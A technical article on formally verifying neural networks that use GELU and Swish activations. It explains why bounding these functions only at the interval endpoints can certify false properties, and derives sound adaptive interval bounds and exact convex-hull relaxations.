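# Bounding GELU and Swish in Neural Network Verification: Convex Hulls and the Interior Minimum

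## What does a verifier need to know about an activation function?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, not just the inputs someone has tested. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and tries to prove that the statement holds everywhere in the region. Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to handle. The difficulty comes from activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply to those sums. For years the default activation was ReLU, max(0, x), and much of the verification literature focuses on it. Many current models instead use GELU or Swish, smooth curves that dip below zero before they rise, and some reasoning that is valid for ReLU fails for them.

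### The statement to prove

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, consider a network whose input x can lie anywhere in a box, so each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. The output is a vector y. The property to verify is a linear inequality aᵀy ≤ d, where aᵀy is a weighted sum of the outputs and d is a threshold, and it must hold for every x in the box. It holds exactly when the maximum of aᵀy − d over the box is zero or less, so verifying it is an optimisation problem.

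The usual example is an image classifier, which computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If each pixel in an image of a handwritten eight can change in brightness by at most some small ε, the possible images form a box. The classifier is robust at this image if no other class scores higher than "eight" anywhere in the box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write this as one inequality for each other class, requiring that class's score minus the true class's score to be at most zero.

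A search for a misclassified image can fail even when one exists. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small network at ε = 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) with 200 steps of gradient search from ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a "two".

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Most scalable verifiers therefore compute an upper bound on the true maximum instead. If that bound is zero or less, the property holds.

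### Sums are easy, activations are not

A layer first computes weighted sums plus constants, z = Wx + b (an affine map), and then applies the activation to each entry of z separately. The affine part is easy for two reasons. First, a weighted sum over a box is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, so finding the maximum takes no search. Second, composing affine maps gives another affine map, so a network made only of affine layers would be equivalent to a single affine layer.

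Activation functions complicate verification, so verifiers replace each activation's curve with something simpler that encloses it. To do this, they need an input interval for the neuron and bounds on the activation over that interval. The input interval [l, u] is a range in which the verifier has proved that the neuron's weighted sum stays; l and u are also called the pre-activation bounds. A bound on the activation is sound if no point of the curve violates it anywhere on [l, u], and a sound bound is tight if it lies close to the curve. The most common choice is a linear relaxation, which is a pair of straight lines, one below the curve and one above it. A bound-propagating verifier uses only these lines, and the activation's formula matters only for finding them.

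The tightest convex bounds on a single neuron come from the convex hull of its activation over [l, u], which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the hull's two boundaries. The lower envelope is the greatest convex function that stays below the activation, and the upper envelope is the smallest concave function that stays above it.

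For ReLU the hull is a triangle. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, wrote it as three inequalities between a neuron's input z and its output h, for an interval with l < 0 < u:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is the chord, the straight line through the endpoints of the graph. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line there, so there is nothing to relax.

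The triangle has two lower edges, but a linear relaxation allows only one lower line. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, allows any line h ≥ a·z with a between 0 and 1, and picks a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, which is (1 − a)u²/2 + a·l²/2. Because the area is linear in a, it is smallest at either a = 0 or a = 1.

### A network with two hidden neurons

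Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the following network.

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1,  h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 3, which holds by a wide margin. Where z₁ is positive, y is at most 2z₁ − z₂ = x₂ − 1, which never exceeds 0. Elsewhere y = −h₂, which also never exceeds 0. The maximum is 0, reached at the corner (−1, −1). Nobody can do this by hand on a network of realistic size, so we next apply the two standard methods to this example.

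Interval propagation pushes ranges forward through the network. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre and radius. The centre passes through the weights and constants like an ordinary input, while the radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so z₁ has centre 0 and radius 2, giving the interval [−2, 2], and z₂ has centre 1 and radius 3, giving [−2, 4]. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the ends of each interval gives the ends of the output interval. This puts h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 4]. The upper bound on y is therefore 2·2 − 0 = 4, which is more than 3, so interval propagation does not give a proof.

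The 4 comes from combining h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, but no input produces both values. The first neuron outputs 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second outputs 4. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same two inputs.

Backward linear propagation does keep it. The method, which Zhang and colleagues set out for general activations, starts from the output and replaces each activation by one of its two lines until only the inputs are left. Here it starts from y = 2h₁ − h₂ and looks for something that is never smaller than y. The coefficient of h₁ is +2, so a larger h₁ means a larger y, and the safe replacement for h₁ is its upper line. The coefficient of h₂ is −1, so y is largest when h₂ is smallest, and the safe replacement for h₂ is its lower line. (For a lower bound on y the two choices swap.) The upper line of the first neuron is the chord over [−2, 2], which is ½z₁ + 1. For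 the second neuron u = 4 exceeds |l| = 2, so CROWN's rule picks the line h₂ ≥ z₂. Substituting gives

y ≤ 2(½z₁ + 1) − z₂ = z₁ − z₂ + 2

and then, with the affine layer put in exactly,

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 2 = 1 − x₁

The x₂ terms have cancelled, which could not have happened with intervals, leaving a linear function on a box. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the closed form for a lower bound. The corresponding upper bound is the value at the centre of the box plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2, which proves the property y ≤ 3.

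The choice of lower line affects how tight the bound is. If the second neuron's lower line had been h₂ ≥ 0, which is equally sound, the result would have been y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2, with a maximum of 4, no better than plain intervals give. Later verifiers therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps (slope optimisation) instead of using a fixed rule.

In a deeper network, the substitution repeats layer by layer, and every neuron needs its own [l, u] before the verifier can draw its lines. The verifier can get these intervals from interval propagation, or it can treat each inner neuron as if it were the output and run the backward pass on it. The second option gives tighter intervals, but Kern and colleagues point out that its running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Loose lines in early layers also widen the intervals of later ones, which forces looser lines there. The method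 is still fast enough that Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

### Failing to prove, and proving what is false

The property y ≤ 1 is also true of the same network, but the bound is still 2, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, both weighted sums are 0 and both neurons output 0, but the upper line permits h₁ = 1 there, which alone adds 2 to the bound. A method that can fail to prove true properties is incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on verified explanations of network decisions, describes the same outcome as a "don't know" state that arises because the bounds are too loose. An "unknown" answer leaves the user without a certificate, but it doesn't lead anyone to believe something false.

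Suppose instead that a programmer gets one sign wrong and enters the upper line of the first neuron as ½z₁ − 1. The same arithmetic now returns −2, and the verifier reports that y ≤ −1 holds for every input. This is false, since y = 0 at the corner (−1, −1). A verifier that can make this mistake is unsound. Such an error is nasty because −2 looks like a tighter upper bound than 2.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a sound algorithm as one that is right whenever it declares a property true, and a complete algorithm as one that declares every true property true. Soundness and completeness do not imply each other. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method, DLV, whose original implementation is complete but may not be sound, while the survey's own version is sound but not complete. Bound propagation is sound if every line is sound on an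 interval that contains the neuron's input, because each substitution can then only raise the upper bound, but a single unsound line on one neuron voids the guarantee for the whole network.

Unsoundness is also hard to detect from a verifier's output. If a verifier reports "verified" and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the report is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addressed this by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples, so that any "verified" answer on those instances is an error. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The yearly competition of verification tools has since adopted the idea, and every instance in its soundness benchmark has a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). However, the networks in that benchmark use only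 ReLU activations, so it would not catch a faulty bounding line for GELU or Swish.

### GELU and Swish

GELU is the function x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most x. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, arrived at it from a random mask: keep the input x with probability Φ(x), replace it by zero otherwise, and take the average. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones almost vanish, and moderately negative ones give small negative outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also offered two approximations that are faster to compute, x·σ(1.702x) and

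0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)])

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They ran all their own experiments with the tanh version, so a network that carries the label GELU may in fact compute a slightly different curve.

Swish has two origins. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed x·σ(x) under the name SiLU for networks that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used a program to assemble candidate activations from elementary operations and trained a small image classifier with each one. The best performer was x·σ(βx), with β either fixed or learned, which they called Swish. At β = 1 Swish is the SiLU, at β = 0 it is the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Ramachandran and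 colleagues liken GELU's shape to Swish with β = 1.4.

GELU and Swish are both widely used. Kern and colleagues list GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers as models that use GELU, and LLaMA, the image detector YOLOv4 and most versions of YOLOv7 as models that use Swish or a variant of it. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) names BERT and GPT as the most notable uses of GELU, and replaces ReLU with GELU in a network that plays Atari games.

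The backward pass can handle GELU and Swish because it needs only two sound lines per neuron, whatever the shape of the curve between them. Zhang and colleagues kept all slopes at zero or above to simplify the exposition, but noted that their theorem extends to negative slopes. This matters here because GELU and Swish decrease for some inputs. The lines lose no precision for a ReLU neuron whose input interval lies on one side of zero, but they always leave some gap for GELU, which, as Hendrycks and Gimpel stress, is not linear even for positive inputs.

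The more serious change is the dip, which makes both functions non-monotonic. As the input increases, they fall to a minimum at a moderately negative input (about −1.28 for the SiLU, according to Elfwing and colleagues) and then rise. Trained networks do use this region. In a 32-layer image classifier with β = 1, Ramachandran and colleagues found a large share of the neurons' inputs between −5 and 0. Interval propagation gave the output ranges [0, 2] and [0, 4] above by evaluating the activation at the two ends of the input interval, and Gowal and colleagues state explicitly that this step requires a monotonic activation.

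## Why do bounds taken at the endpoints fail for GELU and Swish?

The endpoint rule can fail for GELU and Swish because it evaluates an activation only at l and u and can miss the dip in their curves. Deriving the exact shape of the curves helps show when these two evaluations are enough and what else a verifier has to check.

### The shape of GELU

Let φ be the standard normal density, the bell curve, so that Φ′ = φ. The product rule applied to f(x) = x·Φ(x) gives

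f′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x)

The density satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so differentiating again gives

f″(x) = 2φ(x) − x²φ(x) = φ(x)(2 − x²)

*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives both formulas and works out the signs. Since φ is always positive, f″ has the sign of 2 − x². The slope of GELU therefore decreases up to x = −√2, increases from −√2 to √2, and then decreases again. The points ±√2 ≈ ±1.4142 are the inflection points, where the curve changes the direction in which it bends. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as curved at all points, but strictly speaking these two are exceptions.

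GELU decreases up to a single point m and increases after it, because its slope changes sign only once. The slope is close to 0 far to the left and decreases to about −0.129 at x = −√2, so it is negative up to there. It then increases until x = √2, passing through Φ(0) = ½ at x = 0, so it crosses zero exactly once, at a point m between −√2 and 0. Past √2 the slope decreases towards 1, so it stays positive.

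The minimiser m solves Φ(m) = −mφ(m), which has no closed-form solution. The slope is negative at −√2 and positive at 0, so bisection between these points gives m ≈ −0.7518, with f(m) ≈ −0.1700.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove part of this without derivatives in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They consider any activation that multiplies x by a gate, a function that never decreases and goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. Such an activation cannot decrease for positive x. GELU and SiLU are also negative at every negative input and tend to 0 on the far left, so by continuity each has a lowest point at some negative input. This argument does not establish whether there is only one dip, but the signs of f″ do.

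### SiLU, and Swish for other values of β

The logistic sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so for f(x) = x·σ(x)

f′(x) = σ(x)·[1 + x(1 − σ(x))]

f″(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·[2 − x·tanh(x/2)]

The term x·tanh(x/2) is even, equals 0 at x = 0, and grows without limit as |x| increases. It therefore equals 2 at exactly two points, about ±2.3994, and f″ has the same sign pattern as for GELU. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, report the same inflection points for both functions. The slope argument also applies to the SiLU, so it too falls to one minimum and then rises.

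Setting the derivative of Swish, f(x) = x·σ(x), to zero gives x(1 − σ(x)) = −1, which rearranges to x·σ(x) = x + 1. The minimum value is therefore the minimiser m plus 1. Numerically, m ≈ −1.2785 and f(m) ≈ −0.2785.

Swish with any β > 0 needs no separate analysis, since

x·σ(βx) = (1/β)·(βx)·σ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β

The graph of Swish is the SiLU's graph shrunk by a factor of β in both directions (or enlarged, if β is below 1). The minimiser, the minimum value and the inflections are all divided by β. Slopes stay the same because both directions are scaled equally. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives the range of Swish's slope as (1 − c′, c′), with the same constant c′ for every β, but gives bounds on the second derivative that depend on β.

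| | GELU | SiLU | Swish, β > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser m | −0.7518 | −1.2785 | −1.2785/β |
| Minimum value | −0.1700 | −0.2785 | −0.2785/β |
| Inflections | ±1.4142 | ±2.3994 | ±2.3994/β |
| Smallest and largest slope | −0.129, 1.129 | −0.100, 1.100 | −0.100, 1.100 |

The faster of the two approximations to GELU, x·σ(1.702x), is Swish with β = 1.702, so the scaling also gives its minimum, −0.1636. Exact GELU has a lower minimum, −0.1700, so a lower bound computed for the approximation can be false for the exact function.

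### Half the input plus an even function

Both gates can be written as ½ plus an odd function, meaning one whose output changes sign when its input does. For GELU, Φ(x) = ½ + ½erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, and for the SiLU, σ(x) = ½ + ½tanh(x/2). Multiplying by x gives

GELU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·erf(x/√2)

SiLU(x) = x/2 + (x/2)·tanh(x/2)

In each case the second term is a product of two odd functions, so it is even (the same at x and −x), and it is never negative. ReLU also has this form, x/2 + |x|/2, and GELU and SiLU replace the corner of |x|/2 with a smooth curve.

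Two identities follow. Subtracting f(−x) from f(x) cancels the even part and leaves

f(x) − f(−x) = x

and differentiating this gives

f′(x) + f′(−x) = 1

By the second identity, the slope at x exceeds 1 exactly when the slope at −x is negative. That happens for every x above |m|, so above 0.7518 for GELU and above 1.2785 for the SiLU. Ramachandran and colleagues put the threshold for the SiLU at around 1.25. (Anyone who copies their derivative for general β should note that its third line has σ(x) where σ(βx) belongs. The final line is correct.)

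GELU's slope can exceed 1 even though the function never exceeds x on the positive side. GELU has slope ½ at the origin, so it drops below the line y = x. By the first identity, the gap at x is −f(−x), which reaches its maximum of 0.1700 at x = 0.7518. Beyond that point, GELU rises faster than the line as it approaches it again. An input interval can therefore get wider as it passes through the activation, which never happens with ReLU. For example, GELU maps [1, 2] to [0.841, 1.954], which has width 1.113.

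GELU is steepest at √2, where its slope is 1.1289. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) uses the square of this slope in an upper bound and gives it as 1.272…, but the square of 1.1289 is 1.2744. The printed figure is consistent with truncating the slope to 1.128 before squaring. The difference is tiny, but the printed figure is below the true maximum of the squared slope, so it is not a valid upper bound.

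### A false certificate

Suppose a network has one neuron, which takes an input x in [−2, 1] and outputs y = GELU(x) + 0.1. We want to prove that y > 0 for every such x.

A verifier that uses the endpoint rule computes GELU(−2) ≈ −0.046 and GELU(1) ≈ 0.841, so it bounds GELU by [−0.046, 0.841]. Adding 0.1 gives a lower bound of about 0.054 on y, and the verifier reports that the property holds. But the true range of GELU on [−2, 1] is [−0.170, 0.841], because the minimiser −0.7518 lies inside the interval. At that point y ≈ −0.070, so the property fails.

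The property fails for every x between about −1.50 and −0.25, which is more than 40 per cent of the interval. Anyone who plotted this network would see the error at once, but in a deep network the same mistake happens at an inner neuron, where nobody looks at the values directly.

Bounds that use only the endpoints are unsound here because they miss the interior minimum, giving an interval narrower than the true range, with a width of 0.887 against 1.011. *Beyond ReLU*, an online guide to verifying networks with different activations, describes this situation but wrongly calls such bounds "overly loose". A programmer might reasonably accept a loose bound in exchange for speed, but not one that certifies a false property. The guide is right to recommend detecting the region around the minimum and handling it separately.

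For comparison, using −0.1700 as the lower bound for GELU on every interval is always sound, because GELU never goes below that value, but the bound can be loose. On [2, 3] it is nearly useless, because GELU is at least 1.954 there.

Sorting the two endpoint values fixes the bounds when the whole interval lies to the left of m, but not when m lies inside the interval. On [−3, −1], for instance, GELU falls from −0.004 to −0.159, so the unsorted rule returns a lower bound that is above the upper bound, and sorting corrects this. On [−2, 1], the values are already in order, so sorting changes nothing. On [−1.5, −0.25], GELU is about −0.100 at both ends, so even after sorting, the verifier treats the neuron as practically constant, although its output goes down to −0.170.

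The endpoint rule is more reliable for upper bounds. Whenever u ≥ 0, the largest value on the interval is f(u), because GELU and Swish are negative at every negative input and increase from zero onwards. The errors are therefore mostly in lower bounds. But a negative weight in the next layer turns a lower bound into an upper bound, so both bounds on the network's output can be wrong.

For a single GELU neuron, the error in the sorted lower bound is always less than 0.170, the depth of the dip. For a weighted sum of neurons, the error can be as much as 0.170 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 17 for 1,000 neurons with weights of size 0.1.

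A false interval can also make backward linear propagation unsound if the verifier takes the neurons' input intervals from interval propagation. If an earlier layer's interval is too narrow, a later neuron's input can fall outside the [l, u] computed for it. The lines for that neuron may bound the curve correctly on [l, u] but cross it outside that interval.

### The adaptive interval rule

The repair is to check where the minimiser m lies. There are three cases:

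- If m ≤ l, the activation rises on the whole interval, and its range is [f(l), f(u)].
- If m ≥ u, it falls on the whole interval, and its range is [f(u), f(l)].
- If l < m < u, it falls and then rises, and its range is [f(m), max(f(l), f(u))].

The cases reduce to a single formula. Let c be m clipped to the interval, so c = l if m is below l, c = u if m is above u, and c = m otherwise. Then

lower bound = f(c),  upper bound = max(f(l), f(u))

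The proof uses only that f is non-increasing up to m and non-decreasing from m on. Take any x in [l, u].

For the lower bound, if m is in [l, u], then c = m, and f(x) ≥ f(m) = f(c) because f(m) is the global minimum of f. If m is below l, then f never decreases on [l, u], so f(x) ≥ f(l) = f(c). If m is above u, then f never increases on [l, u], so f(x) ≥ f(u) = f(c).

For the upper bound, if x ≤ m, then l ≤ x ≤ m, and since f doesn't increase between l and x, f(x) ≤ f(l). If x ≥ m, then m ≤ x ≤ u, and f(x) ≤ f(u). Either way, f(x) is at most the larger of the two endpoint values.

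Both bounds are values of f at points of the interval, so no sound interval can be narrower. If f is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so the result is exactly the range. The proof does not use derivatives or any assumption about how the curve bends. On [−2, 1] the rule returns [−0.170, 0.841] for GELU and needs one more evaluation than the endpoint rule.

Clipping is an established technique in global optimisation. Wilhelm and colleagues state McCormick's rule for bounding a function of a function. The rule's lower bound is a convex lower bound of the outer function, evaluated at the median of the inner function's lower and upper bounds and the point where that convex lower bound is smallest. The median of l, u and m is the clipped point c.

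Swish's β can be a trained parameter, so the verifier has to compute m = −1.2785/β separately for each β. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the trained values of β in Mobile NASNet-A, an image classifier, were spread between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. With β = 0.5, the minimum is −0.557, at x = −2.557. A program that hard-codes the SiLU's minimiser would evaluate the curve at −1.2785 and return −0.442, which is another unsound bound. If training makes β negative, x·σ(βx) rises to a maximum and then falls, and the rule has to be applied to −f. At β = 0 the function is the straight line x/2, and the endpoint rule is correct.

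The rule also depends on the function having only one turning point. Ramachandran and colleagues' search found other activations, including min(x, sin(x)), which follows the sine curve for all positive x. For a function like that, a verifier would have to account for every peak and trough inside the interval. Even for GELU, the stored value of the minimum must be rounded down, because computers hold only finitely many digits.

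### Multiplying the factors separately

Interval arithmetic can also give a sound interval without any information about the minimum. GELU is the product of x and Φ(x), and the rule for products is to bound each factor, multiply the endpoints in all four combinations, and keep the smallest and largest results. For x in [−2, 1], Φ(x) lies in [0.023, 0.841] because Φ never decreases. The smallest product is −2 × 0.841 ≈ −1.683 and the largest is 1 × 0.841 = 0.841, so the resulting interval is [−1.683, 0.841].

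This interval is sound, because for every x the two factors lie within their ranges. But its lower end, −1.683, is about ten times as far below zero as the true minimum. The product equals −1.683 only if the first factor is −2, which happens only at x = −2, and the second is 0.841, which happens only at x = 1. Wilhelm and colleagues call this the dependency problem, the overestimation that arises when interval methods do not recognise that a variable occurs more than once in an expression. The same problem made interval propagation fail in the network with two hidden neurons.

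The overestimate grows as the interval widens. For l < 0 < u, the product rule gives l·Φ(u) as the lower bound, so on [−10, 1] it returns −8.41, although GELU never goes below −0.170. On an interval of positive inputs there is no overestimate, because x and Φ(x) are both positive and increasing, so both are smallest at l and largest at u.

The table shows how the three methods differ as verifiers for x in [−2, 1], on the false property from before and on a true one, GELU(x) + 0.2 > 0.

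| Method | Interval for GELU | GELU(x) + 0.1 > 0 (false) | GELU(x) + 0.2 > 0 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint rule | [−0.046, 0.841] | "verified" | "verified" |
| Adaptive rule | [−0.170, 0.841] | "unknown" | "verified" |
| Product of intervals | [−1.683, 0.841] | "unknown" | "unknown" |

The endpoint rule gives the correct answer for the true property only because 0.2 happens to be larger than the depth of the dip. On a test suite of only true properties, it would score the same as the adaptive rule.

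How much the dependency problem loosens the bounds depends on the formula as well as the function. If a verifier writes GELU as x/2 plus its even part and bounds the two terms separately, the first lies in [−1, 0.5] and the second in [0, 0.955]. The sum lies in [−1, 1.455], so the lower bound is tighter than the product formula gives, but the upper bound is looser. Wilhelm and colleagues note that rearranging a formula can remove the problem for some activations, but not for all. For example, the bipolar sigmoid (1 − e⁻ˣ)/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals tanh(x/2), where x occurs only once. They also show that the problem persists with McCormick's rules, which carry convex and concave functions through a formula in place of constant bounds. On [−3, 3], those rules gave bounds visibly wider than the convex hull when applied to the product formulas for GELU and the SiLU.

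### What a correct interval leaves out

The adaptive rule gives the tightest possible interval for one neuron's output, but an interval contains no information about which input produces which output. Suppose h = GELU(x), with x in [−2, 1] as before, and a later part of the network computes y = h − x. Residual networks contain similar expressions because they add a layer's input to its output.

With intervals, h lies in [−0.170, 0.841] and −x lies in [−1, 2], so y lies in [−1.170, 2.841]. The upper end combines h = 0.841, which requires x = 1, with x = −2.

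The true range is much smaller. The identity f(x) − f(−x) = x implies that y = GELU(x) − x = GELU(−x). When x is in [−2, 1], −x is in [−1, 2], so the adaptive rule gives y the range [−0.170, 1.954].

Straight lines recover most of this, even simple ones. The even part of GELU is never negative, so h ≥ x/2 for every x, which is a sound lower line. For the upper line, take the chord, h ≤ 0.296x + 0.546. It lies above the curve on this interval. To the left of m the curve stays at or below its left endpoint while the chord rises from that point. Between m and 1 the curve bends upwards, so it stays below the straight line joining its own two ends, and neither of those is above the chord. Subtracting x from both lines gives

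−0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.546 − 0.704x

Over [−2, 1] the left side is at least −0.5 and the right side is at most 1.954. The upper bound is now exact, and the lower bound has improved from −1.170 to −0.5. The remaining gap, from −0.5 to the true minimum of −0.170, arises because the lower line touches the curve only at x = 0.

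## What is the exact convex hull of GELU or Swish over an interval?

If an interval contains both inflection points of GELU or Swish, the upper boundary of the convex hull is the chord. The lower boundary is a straight line, then a piece of the curve, then another straight line. On other intervals the hull has fewer pieces. Computing the hull requires the activation's formula and at most two other numbers, which a program can find by bisection.

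### No convex enclosure is smaller

Every sound lower line leaves a gap somewhere, and the gap's location depends on the line. Salman and colleagues build the hull's boundaries from all sound lower and upper lines. At each x, the lower envelope is the highest value that any sound lower line reaches, and the upper envelope is the lowest value that any sound upper line reaches. They prove that the region between the envelopes is exactly the convex hull of the graph. The proof only requires the activation to be bounded on the interval, so it covers GELU and Swish even though they are not monotonic.

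No convex region containing the graph can be smaller than the hull, because it must contain every segment between two points of the graph, and those segments fill the hull.

Salman and colleagues show that when a layer applies an activation such as GELU to each neuron's input separately, combining the single-neuron hulls gives the layer's hull over a box of inputs. This does not extend to deeper networks, where the convex hull of all the values the neurons can take together is strictly smaller than the region the layer hulls allow, so "exact" here means exact for one neuron on a given [l, u].

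### Line, curve, line

GELU and SiLU each have a minimiser m and two inflection points, a on the left and b on the right, at ±1.4142 for GELU and ±2.3994 for SiLU. If l ≤ a and b ≤ u, the curve is concave on [l, a], convex on [a, b] and concave on [b, u].

Imagine a string pulled tight underneath the graph from its left end to its right end. The string leaves the left end in a straight line, meets the curve at some point t₁, follows it through the dip, and leaves it at a point t₂ to run straight to the right end. Wilhelm and colleagues prove that the lower envelope has this shape:

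f(l) + f′(t₁)(x − l)  for x < t₁

f(x)  for t₁ ≤ x ≤ t₂

f(u) + f′(t₂)(x − u)  for x > t₂

The tie points t₁ and t₂ are the points where a line from an endpoint touches the curve as a tangent, so they satisfy

f(t₁) − f(l) = (t₁ − l)·f′(t₁)

f(u) − f(t₂) = (u − t₂)·f′(t₂)

The theorem places t₁ between a and m, and t₂ between m and b. The upper envelope is the chord.

### A safe way to find the tie points

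The tie-point equations have to be solved numerically. To see why bisection is reliable here, draw the tangent at a point t in the convex part and extend it to one end of the interval. Call the height by which it passes above the end of the graph its overshoot:

left overshoot = f(t) − (t − l)·f′(t) − f(l)

right overshoot = f(t) + (u − t)·f′(t) − f(u)

A tie point is a point where the overshoot is zero. The left overshoot has derivative −(t − l)·f″(t), which is negative throughout the convex part, so the overshoot decreases there as t increases. At t = a the overshoot is zero or positive, because the curve is concave on [l, a] and a tangent to a concave curve never passes below it. At t = m the tangent is horizontal at the height of the minimum, so it passes below the left end and the overshoot is negative. The left overshoot therefore has exactly one zero between a and m. By the same reasoning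 in the other direction, the right overshoot has exactly one zero between m and b.

Bisection starts with the bracket [a, m], evaluates the left overshoot at the midpoint, and keeps the half where the sign changes. Twenty steps shrink the width of GELU's bracket from 0.66 to less than 0.000001.

The program still has to choose a point from the last bracket. At the end nearer to m, the overshoot is zero or negative, so the tangent passes through or just below the endpoint of the graph. At the other end, the tangent can pass slightly above the endpoint, which makes it unsound. The error is tiny, but a verifier can avoid it without extra work by always taking the end nearer to m.

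If a tangent to the convex part lies on or below the curve at both l and u, it is a sound lower bound on all of [l, u]. Throughout the convex part, the curve lies on or above the tangent. In each concave part, the curve minus the tangent is also concave, so its minimum is at one of that part's ends, and it is nonnegative at both. The tangent at any point between t₁ and t₂ is therefore a sound lower bound on the whole interval.

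Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, derived the envelopes of tanh and found its tie points with Newton's method. Newton's method is usually faster than bisection, but each step divides by the derivative of the overshoot, which is zero at an inflection point, so a start near a or b can send the iteration far from the solution. Bisection avoids this problem, and a program can combine the two by taking Newton steps inside a bracket that it maintains by bisection.

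Three properties reduce the work further:

- The left tie point depends only on l, and the right one only on u, so a program can compute them separately or store them in advance.
- GELU and Swish are x/2 plus an even function, and adding x/2 does not move a tie point. The right tie point for u is therefore the mirror image of the left tie point for −u, and one routine finds both.
- For Swish with β > 0, the tie points are those of the SiLU on [βl, βu], divided by β. The slopes of the lines stay the same.

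As l goes to minus infinity, t₁ approaches m. By the mirror rule, t₂ approaches −m as u goes to infinity. So on a very wide interval, GELU's lower envelope is almost flat at −0.170 until x reaches about −0.75, follows the curve until about 0.75, and then rises with a slope close to 1. It looks like the two lower edges of ReLU's triangle, slightly lowered and with a rounded corner.

### Why the chord is the upper envelope

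Wilhelm and colleagues argue that the chord is the upper envelope because the activation decreases up to m and increases after it. Their conclusion is correct under the theorem's conditions, but this argument does not prove it. GELU also decreases and then increases on [−5, −0.5], with its minimum at m ≈ −0.752. The chord on this interval runs from about 0 to −0.154. At x = −3, the chord is −0.069 and GELU is −0.004, so the chord is not a sound upper bound.

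This interval contains only one inflection point, so it does not contradict the theorem. But it shows that the proof needs another fact, namely that zero lies in the interval being bounded. The following argument proves that the chord is a sound upper line whenever l ≤ 0 ≤ u.

Subtract x/2 from the curve and from the chord. This does not change which of them is higher. What is left of the curve is its even part,

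e(x) = |x|·k(|x|)

where k(s) is ½erf(s/√2) for GELU and ½tanh(s/2) for the SiLU. In both cases k starts at 0 and increases. What is left of the chord is the chord of e.

For x between 0 and u, e(x) = x·k(x) ≤ x·k(u) because k is increasing. The graph of x·k(u) is the straight line from the origin to the right end of the graph of e, so e stays on or below that line. Similarly, to the left of zero, e stays on or below the straight line from the origin to the left end of its graph.

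The chord of e joins two points whose heights are zero or more, so its height at x = 0 is also zero or more. The chord is therefore at least as high as the line from the origin at x = 0, and the two meet at u. Since both are straight, the chord is at least as high as that line throughout [0, u], and so it is at or above e there. The same argument works on [l, 0], which completes the proof.

Any concave function above the graph must be at least as high as the chord at both ends, so it cannot pass below the chord in between. The chord is therefore the upper envelope, the tightest concave upper bound. This argument also repairs the proof of the theorem, because an interval that contains both inflections always contains zero. It does not use inflection points, and it also applies to any even part of the form |x|·k(|x|) with k increasing from 0, including that of the tanh approximation that many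 programs compute in place of exact GELU.

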